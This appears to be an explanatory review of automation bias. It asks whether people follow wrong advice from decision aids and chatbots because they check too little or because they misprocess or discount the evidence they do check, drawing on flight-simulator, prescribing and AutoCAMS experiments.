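# Why people follow wrong automated advice: too little checking or failed processing of what they check

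## Automation bias and the dispute about its cause

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated aid's output instead of finding and analyzing information oneself. Psychologists first studied it among pilots, and later work has found it in process control and medicine. It concerns decision aids, which give a person an alert, a diagnosis or a recommendation but leave the decision to that person. Such aids are right most of the time, and people usually do better with them than without, but people sometimes follow wrong advice. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes a 1992 flight-simulator study in which an automated checklist wrongly advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire. Of the pilots who had the automated checklist, 75% shut that engine down, compared with 25% of those who used a traditional one.

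Those pilots had other cockpit indicators that contradicted the advice, and automation bias by definition requires such contradicting information. A pilot who follows a wrong instruction with nothing available to contradict it has made an error, but Jovchevski and colleagues would not count it as automation bias.

The usual definition of automation bias comes from a 1996 description by Kathleen Mosier, then at NASA's Ames Research Center, and Linda Skitka, a psychologist at the University of Illinois at Chicago. They described it as the use of automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) adopts this wording. A heuristic is a mental shortcut. Seeking information means looking at the gauge, the chart or the reference book, and processing it means taking in what is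 there and working out what follows. Someone who drops either activity fits the definition, so the definition doesn't specify which of the two fails. In 1998, *Automation bias*, a study of pilots by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, applied the term to the errors that result from this replacement. That makes the term harder to apply, because an observer can see the error but has to infer the replacement.

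The errors come in two kinds. Suppose a doctor enters a prescription and the software displays an alert that the drug interacts dangerously with another medicine the patient takes. The alert is false, and the accurate drug reference on the doctor's desk lists no such interaction. If the doctor cancels the prescription because of the alert, the patient goes without a medicine that would have helped. This is a commission error, which means acting on wrong advice from the aid. Now suppose the two drugs do interact and the reference lists the interaction, but the software displays no alert. If the doctor signs the prescription, the patient is exposed to a medicine that may do harm. This is an omission error, which means missing a problem because the aid did not flag it. Lyell and colleagues ran an experiment in which medical students faced false and missing alerts like these.

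### Four steps from the reference book to the decision

After the false alert appears, the doctor can still avoid the commission error by opening the reference, taking in the information there, weighing it against the alert and deciding accordingly. Each cause researchers have proposed is a failure at one of these steps.

Opening the reference is an example of sampling, which means looking at information that could confirm or refute the aid. A doctor who cancels the prescription because of the alert alone has sampled nothing. Sampling can also be incomplete. Showing that an alert is false may take two pieces of information, such as the entry on interactions and the patient's current dose, and a doctor may look at only one. In *Automation*, her final report to NASA on several years of experiments, Skitka calls this kind of explanation "short-circuited analysis", meaning that people act before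 they have sought out the other evidence. It is close to what researchers call complacency, which is checking an automated system less than its actual reliability warrants.

The doctor may instead open the right page and look through the list of interactions without registering that the second drug is not on it. This is inattentive processing, or "looking but not seeing", and an observer would find it hard to tell this doctor from a careful one.

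Discounting happens when the doctor weighs the evidence. The doctor reads the reference entry and understands that it conflicts with the alert, but gives it too little weight, perhaps because they assume the software is more up to date. Siding with the alert would be sensible if alerts were more accurate than the reference, so an experimenter who wants to call a choice discounting has to know which source deserves more trust and make sure the participants know it too. Lyell and colleagues therefore told their students to rely on the drug reference wherever it disagreed with an alert.

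Even a doctor who believes the reference may cancel the prescription, because cancelling feels safer. Skitka raises a related possibility, "action bias", which is a preference for doing something over doing nothing. In her earlier experiments, the aid consistently recommended some action, while the instruments generally implied no action or a different one. A participant who preferred to act when in doubt would have made the same commission errors as one who deferred to the computer. Action bias would then explain some of the errors without any special influence of automation.

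Researchers disagree on how many of these causes to recognise. Skitka's report distinguishes short-circuited analysis from discounting. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, ran two experiments on a simulated life-support system and concluded that commission errors can arise from incomplete checking, from discounting or from looking without seeing. Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish weak automation bias, in which people follow the aid without consulting the contrary evidence, from strong automation bias, in which people follow it although they are aware of that evidence. The doctor who looked without seeing fits neither category, having consulted the evidence without becoming aware of it. It is more precise to call any error made after consulting the contrary evidence a processing failure, and then to ask whether inattentive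 processing or discounting caused it.

Jovchevski and colleagues also describe two accounts of why people rely on automation. In the cognitive-heuristic account, people do so to save mental effort, while in the overtrust account they believe the system is more capable than it is. Neither account settles whether people err by checking too little or by failing to process what they check. A doctor who trusts the software too much might not open the reference, or might open it and still follow the alert.

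### Skitka's comparison of people with and without an aid

People miss events on instrument panels even without automation, so when someone misses an event that an aid failed to announce, the aid might not be the cause. Skitka tested this with 80 undergraduates, who each completed eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a moving target aligned with a symbol for their own aircraft. They also had to press a button each time the aircraft passed a marked point on a map, and other buttons whenever a gauge moved into its red zone. Half of the students also had an automated monitoring aid, which displayed a message about an event and recommended a response. The experimenters told these students that the aid was not completely reliable, but that the gauges and the map were always accurate.

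The eight flights contained 100 events, and on six of them the aid displayed nothing. On those six, both groups had only the instruments to go by. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44, and students without it missed 0.18. Skitka counted any button press as a sign that the student had noticed the event, even if it was the wrong button, so these were events to which the students did not respond at all. (Her discussion puts the aided group's accuracy on the six events at 65%, but 2.44 misses out of six works out at 59%.)

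On six further events, the aid recommended a response that contradicted the accurate instrument readings, which were on the screen throughout. The students followed the aid on an average of 3.92 of the six events. Only one student made no commission errors, and 23.1% made all six.

Students with the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to 88.67 of the 100 events, against 83.68 for those without it. The aid announced 94% of events, but the students put the figure at about 81% on average. Overestimating its accuracy therefore cannot explain the errors of the group as a whole, which counts against the simplest version of the overtrust account. Students who agreed more strongly that the aid let them "off-load responsibility" for the monitoring did make more errors, with correlations of 0.44 for omission errors and 0.66 for commission errors. But a student who had stopped looking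 at the gauges would probably agree with that statement, and so might one who looked at them and let the aid decide, so the correlations do not show which of the two happened.

Skitka concluded that the aid made people less vigilant. The gap between 2.44 and 0.18 leaves little doubt that the aid mattered, but how it mattered is less certain, because the gauges were always visible and Skitka did not record where anybody looked. A student who pressed the wrong button at the aid's suggestion may have ignored the gauge, glanced at it without taking in the reading, or read it correctly and followed the aid anyway. Skitka accepts this uncertainty for commission errors but considers it clear that omission errors come from reduced vigilance. The same doubt seems to apply to omission errors, however, since a student could have seen the needle in the red zone and taken the absence of a message to mean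 that no response was needed. Commission errors also had no unaided comparison group, since people without the aid could not follow its advice, and Skitka presents the 3.92 only as a descriptive baseline.

### What it means for a step to be a cause

In 2017, two decades after Mosier and Skitka defined automation bias, Lyell and colleagues wrote that it has multiple possible causes, and that the literature was unclear about which of them, or whether all of them, were "genuinely causal", and under which circumstances. They pointed to two sets of findings that are hard to explain with a single cause. Several experiments had linked commission errors to reduced sampling, but in others some people made commission errors after sampling all the information they needed.

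Lyell and colleagues do not define "genuinely causal". One workable definition is that a step is causal if changing it alone would change the error rate. This requires more than a correlation. Suppose, in a hypothetical example, that 100 doctors see the false alert. Sixty do not open the reference, and 48 of them cancel the prescription. The other 40 open it, and 10 of them cancel. The error rate is 80% among those who did not check and 25% among those who did, which looks like strong evidence that skipping the check causes the error.

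If the sixty were shown the open reference, with nothing else changed, and responded as the other forty did, 15 of them would cancel instead of 48. Skipping the check would then have been a cause of most of their errors. But they may have left the reference shut because they already trusted the software over any book. In that case, all 48 might read the entry and still cancel, and skipping the check would have been only a symptom of their trust. The original figures are the same in both cases, so only an experiment that changes whether people check, or something close to one, can tell them apart.

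The cause may well differ between settings, so Lyell and colleagues also ask under what circumstances each explanation applies. Failure to check the reference is a more likely explanation when the doctor has to search for it than when it is already open on the screen. A person can discount conflicting information only after noticing the conflict, and some conflicts are easier to notice than others.

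The answer also determines which remedies are worth trying. A prompt to check can help only people who are not already checking, and how much it helps depends on what they do with the information. Suppose half of all doctors open the reference, nine in ten of those reject the false alert, and nobody rejects it from memory. Then 45% avoid the error, and a prompt that got everyone to open the reference could raise this to 90%. If only two in ten of those who open it reject the alert, the same prompt would raise the figure from 10% to 20%. To help the remaining doctors, a hospital could try a clearer layout if they are overlooking the entry, or better information about how often the alerts are wrong if they are discounting it.

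Blame may also depend on why a person followed the wrong advice. Jovchevski and colleagues associate negligence with following an aid without consulting the evidence. They treat following an aid while fully aware of the evidence as deference to the system, which they think compromises a person's duty to exercise judgement.

Asking people afterwards does not reliably reveal which step failed. Mosier and colleagues found that pilots describing how they had reached their decisions were likely to "remember" cues they had expected but that had not been there. To know whether someone checked, an experimenter therefore needs a record, made at the time, of what that person opened.

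## Errors from checking too little

The simplest explanation of automation bias is that people do not open the information that would show the aid is wrong. This explanation makes three claims: users of an aid that is nearly always right learn that checking rarely changes anything, so they check less, and when the aid does go wrong, they do not open the item that would have exposed the mistake. Any one of these claims could be false even if the others were true. For example, people might keep checking an aid that has never failed, or they might check less but still open the one item that matters.

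*Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010) describes how people might learn to check less. Each correct recommendation raises their trust in the aid, and as their trust grows they put less effort into checking. With a reliable aid this almost never has bad consequences, so the saved effort acts as a reward and they check even less the next time. A failure lowers their trust and makes them more careful. If this is right, people check the most reliable aids least, which makes them less likely to catch the few mistakes those aids make.

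### How researchers measure sampling

In Skitka's flight simulations the gauges were always on the screen, so nobody could tell which students had read them. Psychologists at the Berlin Institute of Technology solved this problem by hiding the evidence until someone asked for it. Their participants supervise AutoCAMS, a simulation of a spacecraft's life-support system. The system regulates oxygen, pressure, carbon dioxide and temperature by itself until something fails, such as a valve or a sensor. An aid then raises an alarm, names the fault and recommends a repair. Participants can check the diagnosis against tank levels, flow rates and graphs of the last few minutes. Each of these appears only when they click on it and disappears after ten seconds, and the computer logs every click.

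The experimenters use this log to calculate what proportion of the necessary readings a participant opened before accepting a diagnosis. A score of 0 means that the participant opened none of them, and a score of 1 means that the participant opened them all. Manzey and colleagues count two to four necessary readings for most faults in the simulation, because one relevant reading may not be enough to check a diagnosis. Suppose, to simplify, that the aid diagnoses a leaking oxygen valve when the valve is really blocked. Either fault would lower the cabin's oxygen level, and only the flow rate and the tank level together tell them apart. A participant who opened only the oxygen graph would find that it agreed with the aid and would have no way to discover the mistake.

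The score weights all the necessary readings equally, so someone who opens two out of three gets 0.67 whether or not the missing one was decisive. A participant who scores 1 may still not have understood the readings. Understanding them is difficult because participants have to relate one reading to another, and each stays visible for only ten seconds.

Checking time is a cruder measure. Reichenbach and colleagues timed how long participants took after the alarm to accept or reject the diagnosis. A long time may mean that the participant checked carefully, or that they were confused or busy with something else, such as the other AutoCAMS tasks of recording a reading every minute and clicking on a symbol that appears at unpredictable moments. In Reichenbach's experiment, two groups differed in how many of the necessary readings they opened but not significantly in how long they took.

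A disadvantage of hiding the readings is that people may check less in AutoCAMS than they would if the same gauges were always visible, because each check takes a click and a short wait.

When the evidence is already in view, researchers can use an eye tracker to measure how much of it people check. A radiologist reading a mammogram has the whole image on the screen, with or without software that marks suspicious places on it. If reduced sampling causes omission errors here, radiologists who have the marks should look at less of the unmarked area and miss more of the tumours in it. An eye tracker records fixations, the short pauses in which the eye rests on one spot. From these, researchers can work out how much of an image someone looked at, or what share of their time they spent on one region. The measure can be wrong in both directions, because a person may fixate a tumour without recognising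 it or notice something slightly to the side of where they are looking.

### Training with and without failures

In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey used AutoCAMS to test whether people check an aid more after they have seen it fail. They recruited 24 engineering students and later excluded one who had not followed the instructions. The students learned to find faults by hand in a four-hour session. On another day they learned to work with the aid, and the experimenters warned all of them that it might fail and that they should cross-check it. For half of the students, the aid then handled all ten practice faults correctly. For the other half, it raised no alarm for two of the ten, and the experimenters gave feedback after each practice unit so that the students knew what they had missed.

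A 100-minute test with 14 faults followed. The aid announced and correctly diagnosed faults 1 to 9, 11 and 12. It raised no alarm for faults 10 and 13. For fault 14, it raised an alarm but gave a wrong diagnosis.

Over the first nine faults, the students opened an average of 60% of the readings they needed to verify the diagnosis. At the fourteenth fault, 17 of the 23 students (74%) ordered the wrong repair. These 17 had opened 49% of the necessary readings on the first nine faults, while the six who rejected the wrong diagnosis had opened 89%. This difference existed well before the aid gave any wrong diagnosis, which suggests that the students who made the error were already in the habit of checking less. It does not prove that the habit caused the error, because a student who was poor at diagnosing faults, or who cared little about the task, might both open fewer readings and make worse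 use of the ones they opened.

Bahner and colleagues also found that, of the 17 students who ordered the wrong repair, about 80% (roughly 14) had left at least one necessary reading unopened just beforehand, while about 20% (roughly three) had opened them all. These figures cover only the students who made the error. How much a complete check protected people also depends on how many of the six successful students made one. If all six did, then nine students in total checked completely and three of them still followed the aid, compared with all 14 of those who checked incompletely. If fewer than six did, the failure rate among complete checkers was higher than a third. Incomplete checking therefore probably accounts for most of the errors in this experiment, but a complete check still left a considerable risk.

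Bahner, Manzey and Hüper had also run a companion experiment with 24 participants, in which the failures during training were wrong diagnoses instead of missing alarms. One group encountered some of these failures during practice, and the other only heard that failures might occur. In the test that followed, the group that had encountered wrong diagnoses checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly. Because the groups differed only in their training, this is good evidence that experiencing failures changes how much people check. The experiment provides less evidence about errors because, according to Manzey and colleagues, five of the 24 participants (21%) followed a wrong diagnosis in the test, too few for a useful comparison of two groups of twelve.

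The gap between 21% and 74% is surprising for two experiments with such similar designs. Training explains only part of it. Nobody in the missed-alarm experiment had seen a wrong diagnosis before the critical one, whereas half of the participants in the companion experiment had. Even if all five errors in the companion experiment came from the half who had not, that group's error rate would be 42%, still far below 74%. The share of errors that follow a complete check also varies. Reichenbach and colleagues reviewed the laboratory's experiments up to that point and put this share at up to 50%.

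Together, the two experiments suggest that people learn separately, for each function of an aid, whether checking is worthwhile, which broadly fits the sampling explanation. Students who had experienced missing alarms looked at the system more often while the aid was silent, but they checked its diagnoses no more thoroughly than the other students. Participants who had experienced wrong diagnoses checked the diagnoses more thoroughly, but they looked at the system no more often while the aid was silent. If people simply came to trust or distrust the aid as a whole, either kind of failure should have increased both kinds of checking. Bahner and colleagues contrast these results with a 1996 study in which Muir and Moray found that distrust spreads from one function of a system to another.

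There is less evidence that people gradually stop checking an aid that keeps being right. In the experiment by Reichenbach and colleagues, which appears to be the second one in Manzey and colleagues' paper, two groups each received 20 correct diagnoses over two hours. One group had seen the aid give a wrong diagnosis at the very start, which made them check more. They opened 97.4% of the necessary readings, compared with 92.0% in the other group. The share did not change significantly in either group over the two hours, although the group that had seen no failure reported increasing trust in the aid over the first three half-hours. Bahner and colleagues likewise found no significant change over their first nine faults. Checking may take longer than two hours to decline, particularly when an experimenter has just told people always to cross-check.

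### When the aid gives no alarm

Omission errors need a different measure because the aid gives no diagnosis to verify. People can catch a fault that the aid has missed only by looking at the system while the aid indicates that all is well. Researchers who study warning systems distinguish compliance, which is acting when the aid raises an alarm, from reliance, which is taking no precautions when it is silent.

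Bahner and colleagues measured the opposite of reliance by counting how often each student clicked on a reading in the two minutes before a fault. Students who had experienced missing alarms in training made 19.06 clicks a minute, and the others made 14.43. At the tenth fault, the first for which the aid raised no alarm, 18.2% of the students with that experience and 80% of those without it failed to notice the problem before the system reached an extreme state. By the next missing alarm, three faults later, the rates were nearly equal, at 18.2% and 22.2%, apparently because one real failure had taught the second group what the warning beforehand had not. (The second group's percentages fit ten students at the first missing alarm and nine at the next, though the group had at least eleven members.)

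Looking more often does not seem to fully explain why the students who had seen missing alarms caught the fault. When Bahner and colleagues compared the students who caught the first missed fault with those who did not, they found no significant difference in how often the two groups had clicked. If looking too rarely were the only reason students missed the fault, those who caught it should have looked more.

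The numbers are small, so a real difference could easily have gone undetected. The measure is also coarse, since a click on the healthy nitrogen supply counts as much as a click on the failing oxygen supply. The experience of failure may also have changed how students interpreted what they saw. Someone who has never known the aid to miss a fault may dismiss an odd oxygen reading as a normal fluctuation, which would be a processing failure. Skitka considered omission errors the clearer case of reduced vigilance, but the Berlin data show a clear link between sampling and commission errors and, among individuals, no clear link between sampling and omission errors.

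### Source checking with generative AI

People who ask a chatbot questions are in a similar position to the students in AutoCAMS. They get a fluent answer but have to open other pages to find the evidence for or against it. Ma, Yue and Li (2026), in *Responsible use of generative AI in Chinese vocational education*, recorded the eye movements and screens of 96 vocational students during two timed information-seeking tasks. They randomly assigned 32 students to use only generative AI, 32 only ordinary web search and 32 both. All the students had explicit instructions to verify what they found.

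The students who had only generative AI finished fastest, found the work least demanding and reported the most trust. They also spent a smaller share of their time looking at source evidence, tried less often to check one source against another, and revised their answers less often. This resembles the pattern the sampling explanation predicts.

The students who had both tools could also read a generated answer, yet they spent 27.9% of their looking time on source evidence, more than either of the other groups. They also attempted cross-checking at the highest rate, 78.1%, which would correspond to 25 of the 32 students. A generated answer therefore does not seem to stop people from checking when they have other sources within easy reach and someone has asked them to check. The students who had only generative AI may have checked less because checking was harder for them or because they had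 fewer sources to look at.

Across all three groups, students who looked longer at sources and made more attempts at cross-checking did better on a similar follow-up task. The standardised regression coefficients were 0.28 and 0.31, after adjustment for the type of search and earlier experience with the tools. Trust did not predict performance. The follow-up score does not count commission errors, and the association does not prove that looking at the sources helped. The students were also told to verify, which limits what the experiment can show about everyday use. Ma and colleagues distinguish between verifying when required to and verifying voluntarily.

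### When is a check worth making?

The comparisons so far have been between people who check more and people who check less, or between what people open and everything they could have opened. They don't establish complacency, because they don't account for how much checking the aid's reliability warrants. In 2000 the engineering psychologists Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected that researchers had inferred complacency from missed failures alone. In *Complacency*, an article about accident investigations, the safety consultancy Aerossurance quotes their complaint that the word "complacency" amounts to blaming the operator for not detecting a signal.

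An operator who has several instruments to watch cannot watch all of them all the time. Even the best possible schedule leaves each instrument unobserved for a while, and if a failure happens then, the operator misses it without having done anything wrong. To show complacency, a researcher has to work out how often the operator should have looked and establish that they looked less often.

*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* makes this comparison for a flight simulation in which automation handles one of several tasks. The model assigns a penalty to each way of dividing attention among the tasks, and the way with the lowest penalty is the same however reliable the automation is. Applied to data from an earlier experiment, the model gave higher penalties to people with constant, highly reliable automation, which is consistent with complacency.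 But these people divided their attention more efficiently over time. If growing confidence in the automation had been making them careless, their monitoring should have got worse.

For a decision aid, a short calculation shows when a check is worthwhile. Let r be the probability that the aid is right, and L the loss from following wrong advice. Someone who never checks loses L whenever the aid is wrong, so their average loss for each piece of advice is (1 − r) × L. Now let c be the cost of a check in time and effort, and d the probability that the check reveals the error when there is one. Someone who always checks pays c every time. They also lose L when the aid is wrong and the check does not reveal it, so their average cost is c + (1 − r) × (1 − d) × L. Subtracting one from the other, checking is the cheaper policy when

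(1 − r) × d × L > c.

The left-hand side is the average loss that a check prevents. Take L = 100, c = 3 and d = 0.8. If the aid is right 95% of the time, a check prevents an average loss of 0.05 × 0.8 × 100 = 4, which is more than c, so checking is worthwhile. If the aid is right 97% of the time, a check prevents an average loss of only 0.03 × 0.8 × 100 = 2.4, so checking is no longer worthwhile. The average loss prevented equals c when the aid is right 96.25% of the time.

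A person who applies this rule to the 97% aid never checks, so they follow all of its wrong advice. In an experiment, they would have a commission error rate of 100% without being complacent. With the 95% aid, a person who checks every time still follows one in five pieces of wrong advice, because their checks reveal only four in five. An experimenter therefore cannot tell from either error rate alone whether the person checked as often as they should.

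Under the rule, an incomplete check can also be the best choice. Suppose there are two readings to check. Opening the tank level costs 1 and reveals 60% of wrong diagnoses, and opening the flow rate as well costs another 2 and reveals a further 20%. If the aid is right 95% of the time, opening the tank level prevents an average loss of 3, which is more than its cost. Opening the flow rate prevents a further loss of only 0.05 × 0.2 × 100 = 1, which is less than its cost. The sensible policy is to open only the tank level and accept that some wrong diagnoses will go undetected. If the aid were right only 85% of the time, opening the flow rate would prevent an average loss of 3 and would also be worthwhile.

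In the AutoCAMS experiment, Bahner and colleagues scored their students against a complete check, however long it took. The students opened 60% of the necessary readings, and whether that was too little depends on quantities the experiment did not measure. By the fourteenth fault, the students who had practised with a faultless aid had seen it give 21 correct diagnoses and no wrong ones. After a wrong repair order, they had to look after the failing part by hand for longer and order another repair, which took a minute. Suppose that a wrong order lost them two minutes, that a complete check took ten seconds and that the aid was right 95% of the time. With d at 0.8, a check would have saved an average of 0.05 × 0.8 × 120 = 4.8 seconds, less than half the time it took. The students also received a flat €40, so their pay did not depend on their performance.

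If the loss L is the harm a wrong repair would do to the crew of a real spacecraft, checking is worthwhile at almost any level of reliability. The experimenters had also explicitly asked the students to cross-check, and the students may have been obliged to do so whether or not it saved time. So the students who skipped checks were complacent by the standards of a real control room, but perhaps not by those of the task they had. Ma and colleagues similarly suggest checking chatbot answers more carefully for questions about regulations, safety or money than for creative work, which in effect means checking more as L rises.

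The cost c depends partly on what else people have to do. Manzey and colleagues describe a 2002 experiment by Lorenz and colleagues, also on a simulated process-control task, in which one aid carried out the whole repair unless the operator vetoed it. Operators spent more time cross-checking this aid than one that left the repair to them. The fixed interval for a veto may have given them time they had no better use for, which would explain why more automation did not make them more complacent. Manzey and colleagues warn that the difference in time pressure and strong practice effects make the result hard to interpret.

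People also have to estimate r from experience, which may explain why one failure affects them more than one success. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for such estimates, gives the probability that the next piece of advice will be wrong as (f + 1) / (n + 2), where n is the number of pieces of advice so far and f is the number that were wrong. With L, c and d as before, a check is worthwhile as long as this probability exceeds 3.75%. Someone who has seen only correct advice should therefore keep checking until they have seen 25 correct pieces. If the next piece is wrong, their estimate rises from 3.7% to 7.1%, and they should check until they have seen another 26 correct pieces.

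The calculation reproduces the sharp effect of a single failure that the Berlin experiments found, although real people surely do not calculate like this. It also suggests that the 20 correct diagnoses in Reichenbach and colleagues' experiment may have been too few to make anyone stop checking. In AutoCAMS, the alarm stays on after a wrong repair, so participants find out that the aid misled them, but outside the laboratory, a doctor who cancels a prescription because of a false alert may never find out. Once that doctor has stopped checking, the aid's mistakes no longer enter the doctor's estimate, and the alerts seem more reliable than they are.

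### How poor processing can reduce checking

The probability d depends on processing, that is, on whether someone who opens the right readings takes them in, relates them to each other and believes them over the aid. In the earlier example, the aid is right 95% of the time, L = 100 and c = 3. If the person is worse at interpreting the readings, so that d is 0.5 instead of 0.8, a check prevents an average loss of only 0.05 × 0.5 × 100 = 2.5, which is less than c. The person should then stop checking, even though the aid is no more reliable and a check takes no more effort. With these figures, checking is worthwhile only for someone who would detect more than 60% of the aid's errors.

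Misreading the evidence can also discourage checking in a way the rule leaves out, because a person who checks may wrongly reject correct advice. Suppose that a person who checks rejects 2% of correct advice and that each of these mistakes also causes a loss of 100. Because the aid is right 95% of the time, they add an average loss of 0.95 × 0.02 × 100 = 1.9 to every check. Even for the person whose d is 0.8, the benefit of checking then falls from 4 to 2.1, and checking is no longer worthwhile.

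The AutoCAMS experiments provide tentative evidence of such an effect. Reichenbach and colleagues admitted only participants who had passed a 45-minute test of diagnosing faults by hand, and these participants opened more than 90% of the necessary readings. Bahner and colleagues, who report no such test, found that their students opened 60%. People who know what to do with a reading may be more willing to open it. But the two experiments also used different versions of the simulation, and the aid in the later version carried out the repair itself, so the comparison is only suggestive.

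This possibility changes what we can conclude from a log of unopened readings. A person with d = 0.5 who sensibly leaves the readings closed makes a commission error every time the aid is wrong, and the log records each error as a failure to check. If an experimenter forced that person to open every reading, they would still follow half of the wrong advice. If the experimenter instead made the readings easier to interpret, raising d to 0.8, checking would become worthwhile. The person would then check without prompting and follow only a fifth of the wrong advice.

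## Errors from discounting contrary evidence

A person who has checked the right readings and understood them may still follow the aid. This is discounting only if they give the contrary evidence less weight than its reliability warrants. If the aid is more reliable than the readings, following it is justified, even when the aid turns out to be wrong.

### When following the aid is correct

Suppose that an aid and an instrument disagree about which of two engines is on fire. The aid is right with probability r and the instrument with probability g. Their errors are independent, and before either gave a reading the two engines were equally likely to be burning. Since there are only two answers, exactly one of the sources is right. The probability that the aid is right and the instrument wrong is r(1 − g), and the probability of the reverse is g(1 − r). Once they have disagreed, the chance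 that the aid is right is therefore

r(1 − g) / [r(1 − g) + g(1 − r)].

With r = 0.9 and g = 0.8, the chance that the aid is right when the two disagree is 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.08), or about 0.69, so following the aid is the better choice. A person who follows it will still be wrong in about three of every ten disagreements, and an observer who saw only those three would see someone ignoring an accurate instrument. If the two reliabilities are swapped, the chance falls to 0.31. The chance is above one half whenever r is greater than g, so if both mistakes are equally bad, it is best to follow the more reliable source. If the instrument is always right, the chance is zero. The students in Skitka's flight simulations knew that their gauges were always accurate, so they had no justification for following the aid against a gauge they had read.

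Real aids often take their data from the same sensors as the instruments, so their errors may overlap. Overlap changes how likely the aid is to be right when the two disagree, but the aid is still more likely to be right than the instrument. In the example, independent sources are both right 72% of the time. If they were both right 78% of the time, the aid alone would be right in 12% of cases and the instrument alone in 2%, so the chance that the aid was right in a disagreement would rise to 0.86.

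In most experiments nobody can calculate the correct answer for each choice, but researchers can still look at how a person responds to correct and incorrect advice over many decisions. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) does this with signal detection theory, which separates how well people tell two things apart from how readily they give one of the two responses. Suppose one person follows 84% of correct advice and 50% of wrong advice, while another follows 50% and 16%. By the standard measure they are equally good at telling correct advice from wrong, but the first accepts advice more readily. If the aid is right nine times out of ten on a two-way choice, the first person will be right 81% of the time and the second only 53%. A study that counted only commission errors would still rank the first person as more biased, because they accept about three times as much wrong advice.

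### Scenarios that state the conflict outright

Skitka ran three studies to test whether commission errors came from discounting or from short-circuited analysis, in which people act without looking. She gave students written scenarios that told them what the computer and the gauges each indicated. She reasoned that if the students still favoured the computer, they were discounting the gauges, and if they did not, the errors in her flight simulations must have come from a failure to look.

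In the airplane study, 70 students imagined flying a twin-engine aircraft when they heard a bang and smelled smoke. The computer reported a fire in engine 1 and recommended shutting it down, while the gauges showed that engine 1 was normal and engine 2 was failing. The students had to identify correctly what each source recommended before they could go on. They then made 18 choices, one for each combination of three levels of computer reliability, three levels of gauge reliability, and a near or distant airport. Skitka scored each choice +1 if the student followed the computer and −1 if the student followed the gauges, and the average was 0.01.

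The students mostly followed whichever source was more reliable, so random choice does not explain the average of zero. The distance to the airport made no difference. The spread of the students' scores gives a 95% confidence interval for the average of about −0.07 to 0.09. Even at the upper end, students would follow the computer in only 55% of choices, so a strong general preference for it is unlikely.

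The report gives the highest level of reliability as 99% in some places and 90% in others. When a computer at that level disagrees with gauges that are 80% reliable, the chance that the computer is right is 0.96 if the level is 99% and 0.69 if it is 90%. The computer is the better choice either way, so the inconsistency affects how easy the choices were but not which ones were correct.

Individual scores had two peaks, at −0.33 and +0.33. Skitka concluded that some people systematically prefer automated information and others prefer gauges. The design of the study suggests that the peaks could instead come from how students broke ties. The computer was more reliable in six of the 18 choices, the gauges were more reliable in six, and the two were equal in the remaining six. A student who always followed the more reliable source would score zero over the twelve choices where reliability differed.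 Siding with the computer in every tie would then make the total 6/18, or +0.33, and siding with the gauges in every tie would make it −0.33. Neither habit is an error, because each source has an even chance of being right in a tie. Other patterns of choice can give the same scores, so only the individual answers could show which pattern produced the peaks.

The other two studies also found no average preference for the computer. In the car study, 69 students had to decide whether to stop when the car's computer and its gauges disagreed about whether the engine was overheating, and the average score was −0.01. In the nuclear study, 61 students decided whether to shut down a reactor, with reliabilities of 80% or 90%, and the average score was 0.04. Individual scores in the nuclear study varied much more, spreading almost evenly from −1 to +1.

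### The preference for action

In the airplane study, both sources recommended action. In the car and nuclear studies, only one did, while the other indicated that all was well. The warning came from the computer for half of the students and from the gauges for the other half, so Skitka could test whether people follow a computer because it is a computer or because it tells them to act.

In the nuclear study, the average score was +0.36 when the computer advised a shutdown and −0.38 when the gauges indicated one. Students therefore followed whichever source pointed to a shutdown in slightly over two thirds of their choices. If they had preferred the computer itself, the first figure would have been clearly larger in magnitude than the second. The preference for shutting down also helps to explain why individual scores varied so much, since a student who always shut the reactor down would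 score +1 in the first group and −1 in the second.

The stakes also affected people's choices. Students in the car study leaned towards stopping only when the neighbourhood was safe. In the nuclear study, participants preferred a shutdown more strongly when an overheating reactor could release radioactivity.

Skitka calls this an action bias because students sometimes acted on the less reliable source. Yet acting on it can be sensible when the two possible mistakes have different costs. If p is the chance that the warning is true, a person should act when

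p × (loss from ignoring a true warning) > (1 − p) × (loss from acting needlessly).

Suppose an 80% reliable source warns of a problem and a 90% reliable one indicates that nothing is wrong. If a problem was as likely as not beforehand, the probability p that the warning is true is 0.31. Acting is then worthwhile if ignoring a true warning would be more than 2.25 times as bad as responding needlessly. Ruining an engine is probably that much worse than stopping for no reason on a safe street, though perhaps not on a dangerous one. The students' choices changed with the stakes roughly in line with this rule.

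However, the scenarios do not specify these costs or how common the faults are. If reactors overheated in only 1% of such situations, p would fall from 31% to less than 1%, and a shutdown would be much harder to justify. So the results show that people prefer to act when sources conflict, but not that they are wrong to do so.

The same preference may explain some of the commission errors in the flight simulations, where an unnecessary button press may have seemed harmless. Skitka recommended testing this in a simulator.

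### What the scenarios leave open

Skitka concluded from the three studies that people make commission errors because they fail to seek out other evidence. This follows only if the only other possible cause is discounting. Her written scenarios told students that the gauges contradicted the computer and then tested whether they had understood, so students could not miss the evidence either by failing to look or by looking at a gauge without registering what it showed. A student who made errors in the simulator through inattentive processing would therefore have done as well on the scenarios as one who had never looked at the gauges. The disappearance of the preference supports either cause equally well. In the Berlin experiments, some people followed a wrong diagnosis after opening every necessary reading, so failing to look is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

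The scenarios also stated how reliable each source was, and repeated this before every choice. In ordinary work, people have to learn the reliabilities, and they learn about the two sources at different rates. Suppose a doctor has seen 48 correct alerts and no false ones, but has checked the reference book only three times and found it right each time. By Laplace's rule of succession, the doctor should estimate that the alerts are 98% reliable and the book 80% reliable. When the two disagree, the formula gives a 92% chance that the alert is right. If the book is actually nearly perfect, the doctor gives it far too little weight, despite reasoning sensibly from experience. Written scenarios that state the percentages cannot detect this kind of discounting.

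The students were also making imaginary decisions, without gauges to watch or a target to track. Still, the studies rule out, at least on average, a general tendency to devalue information because it comes from a gauge rather than a computer.

### How advice changes the weighing of evidence

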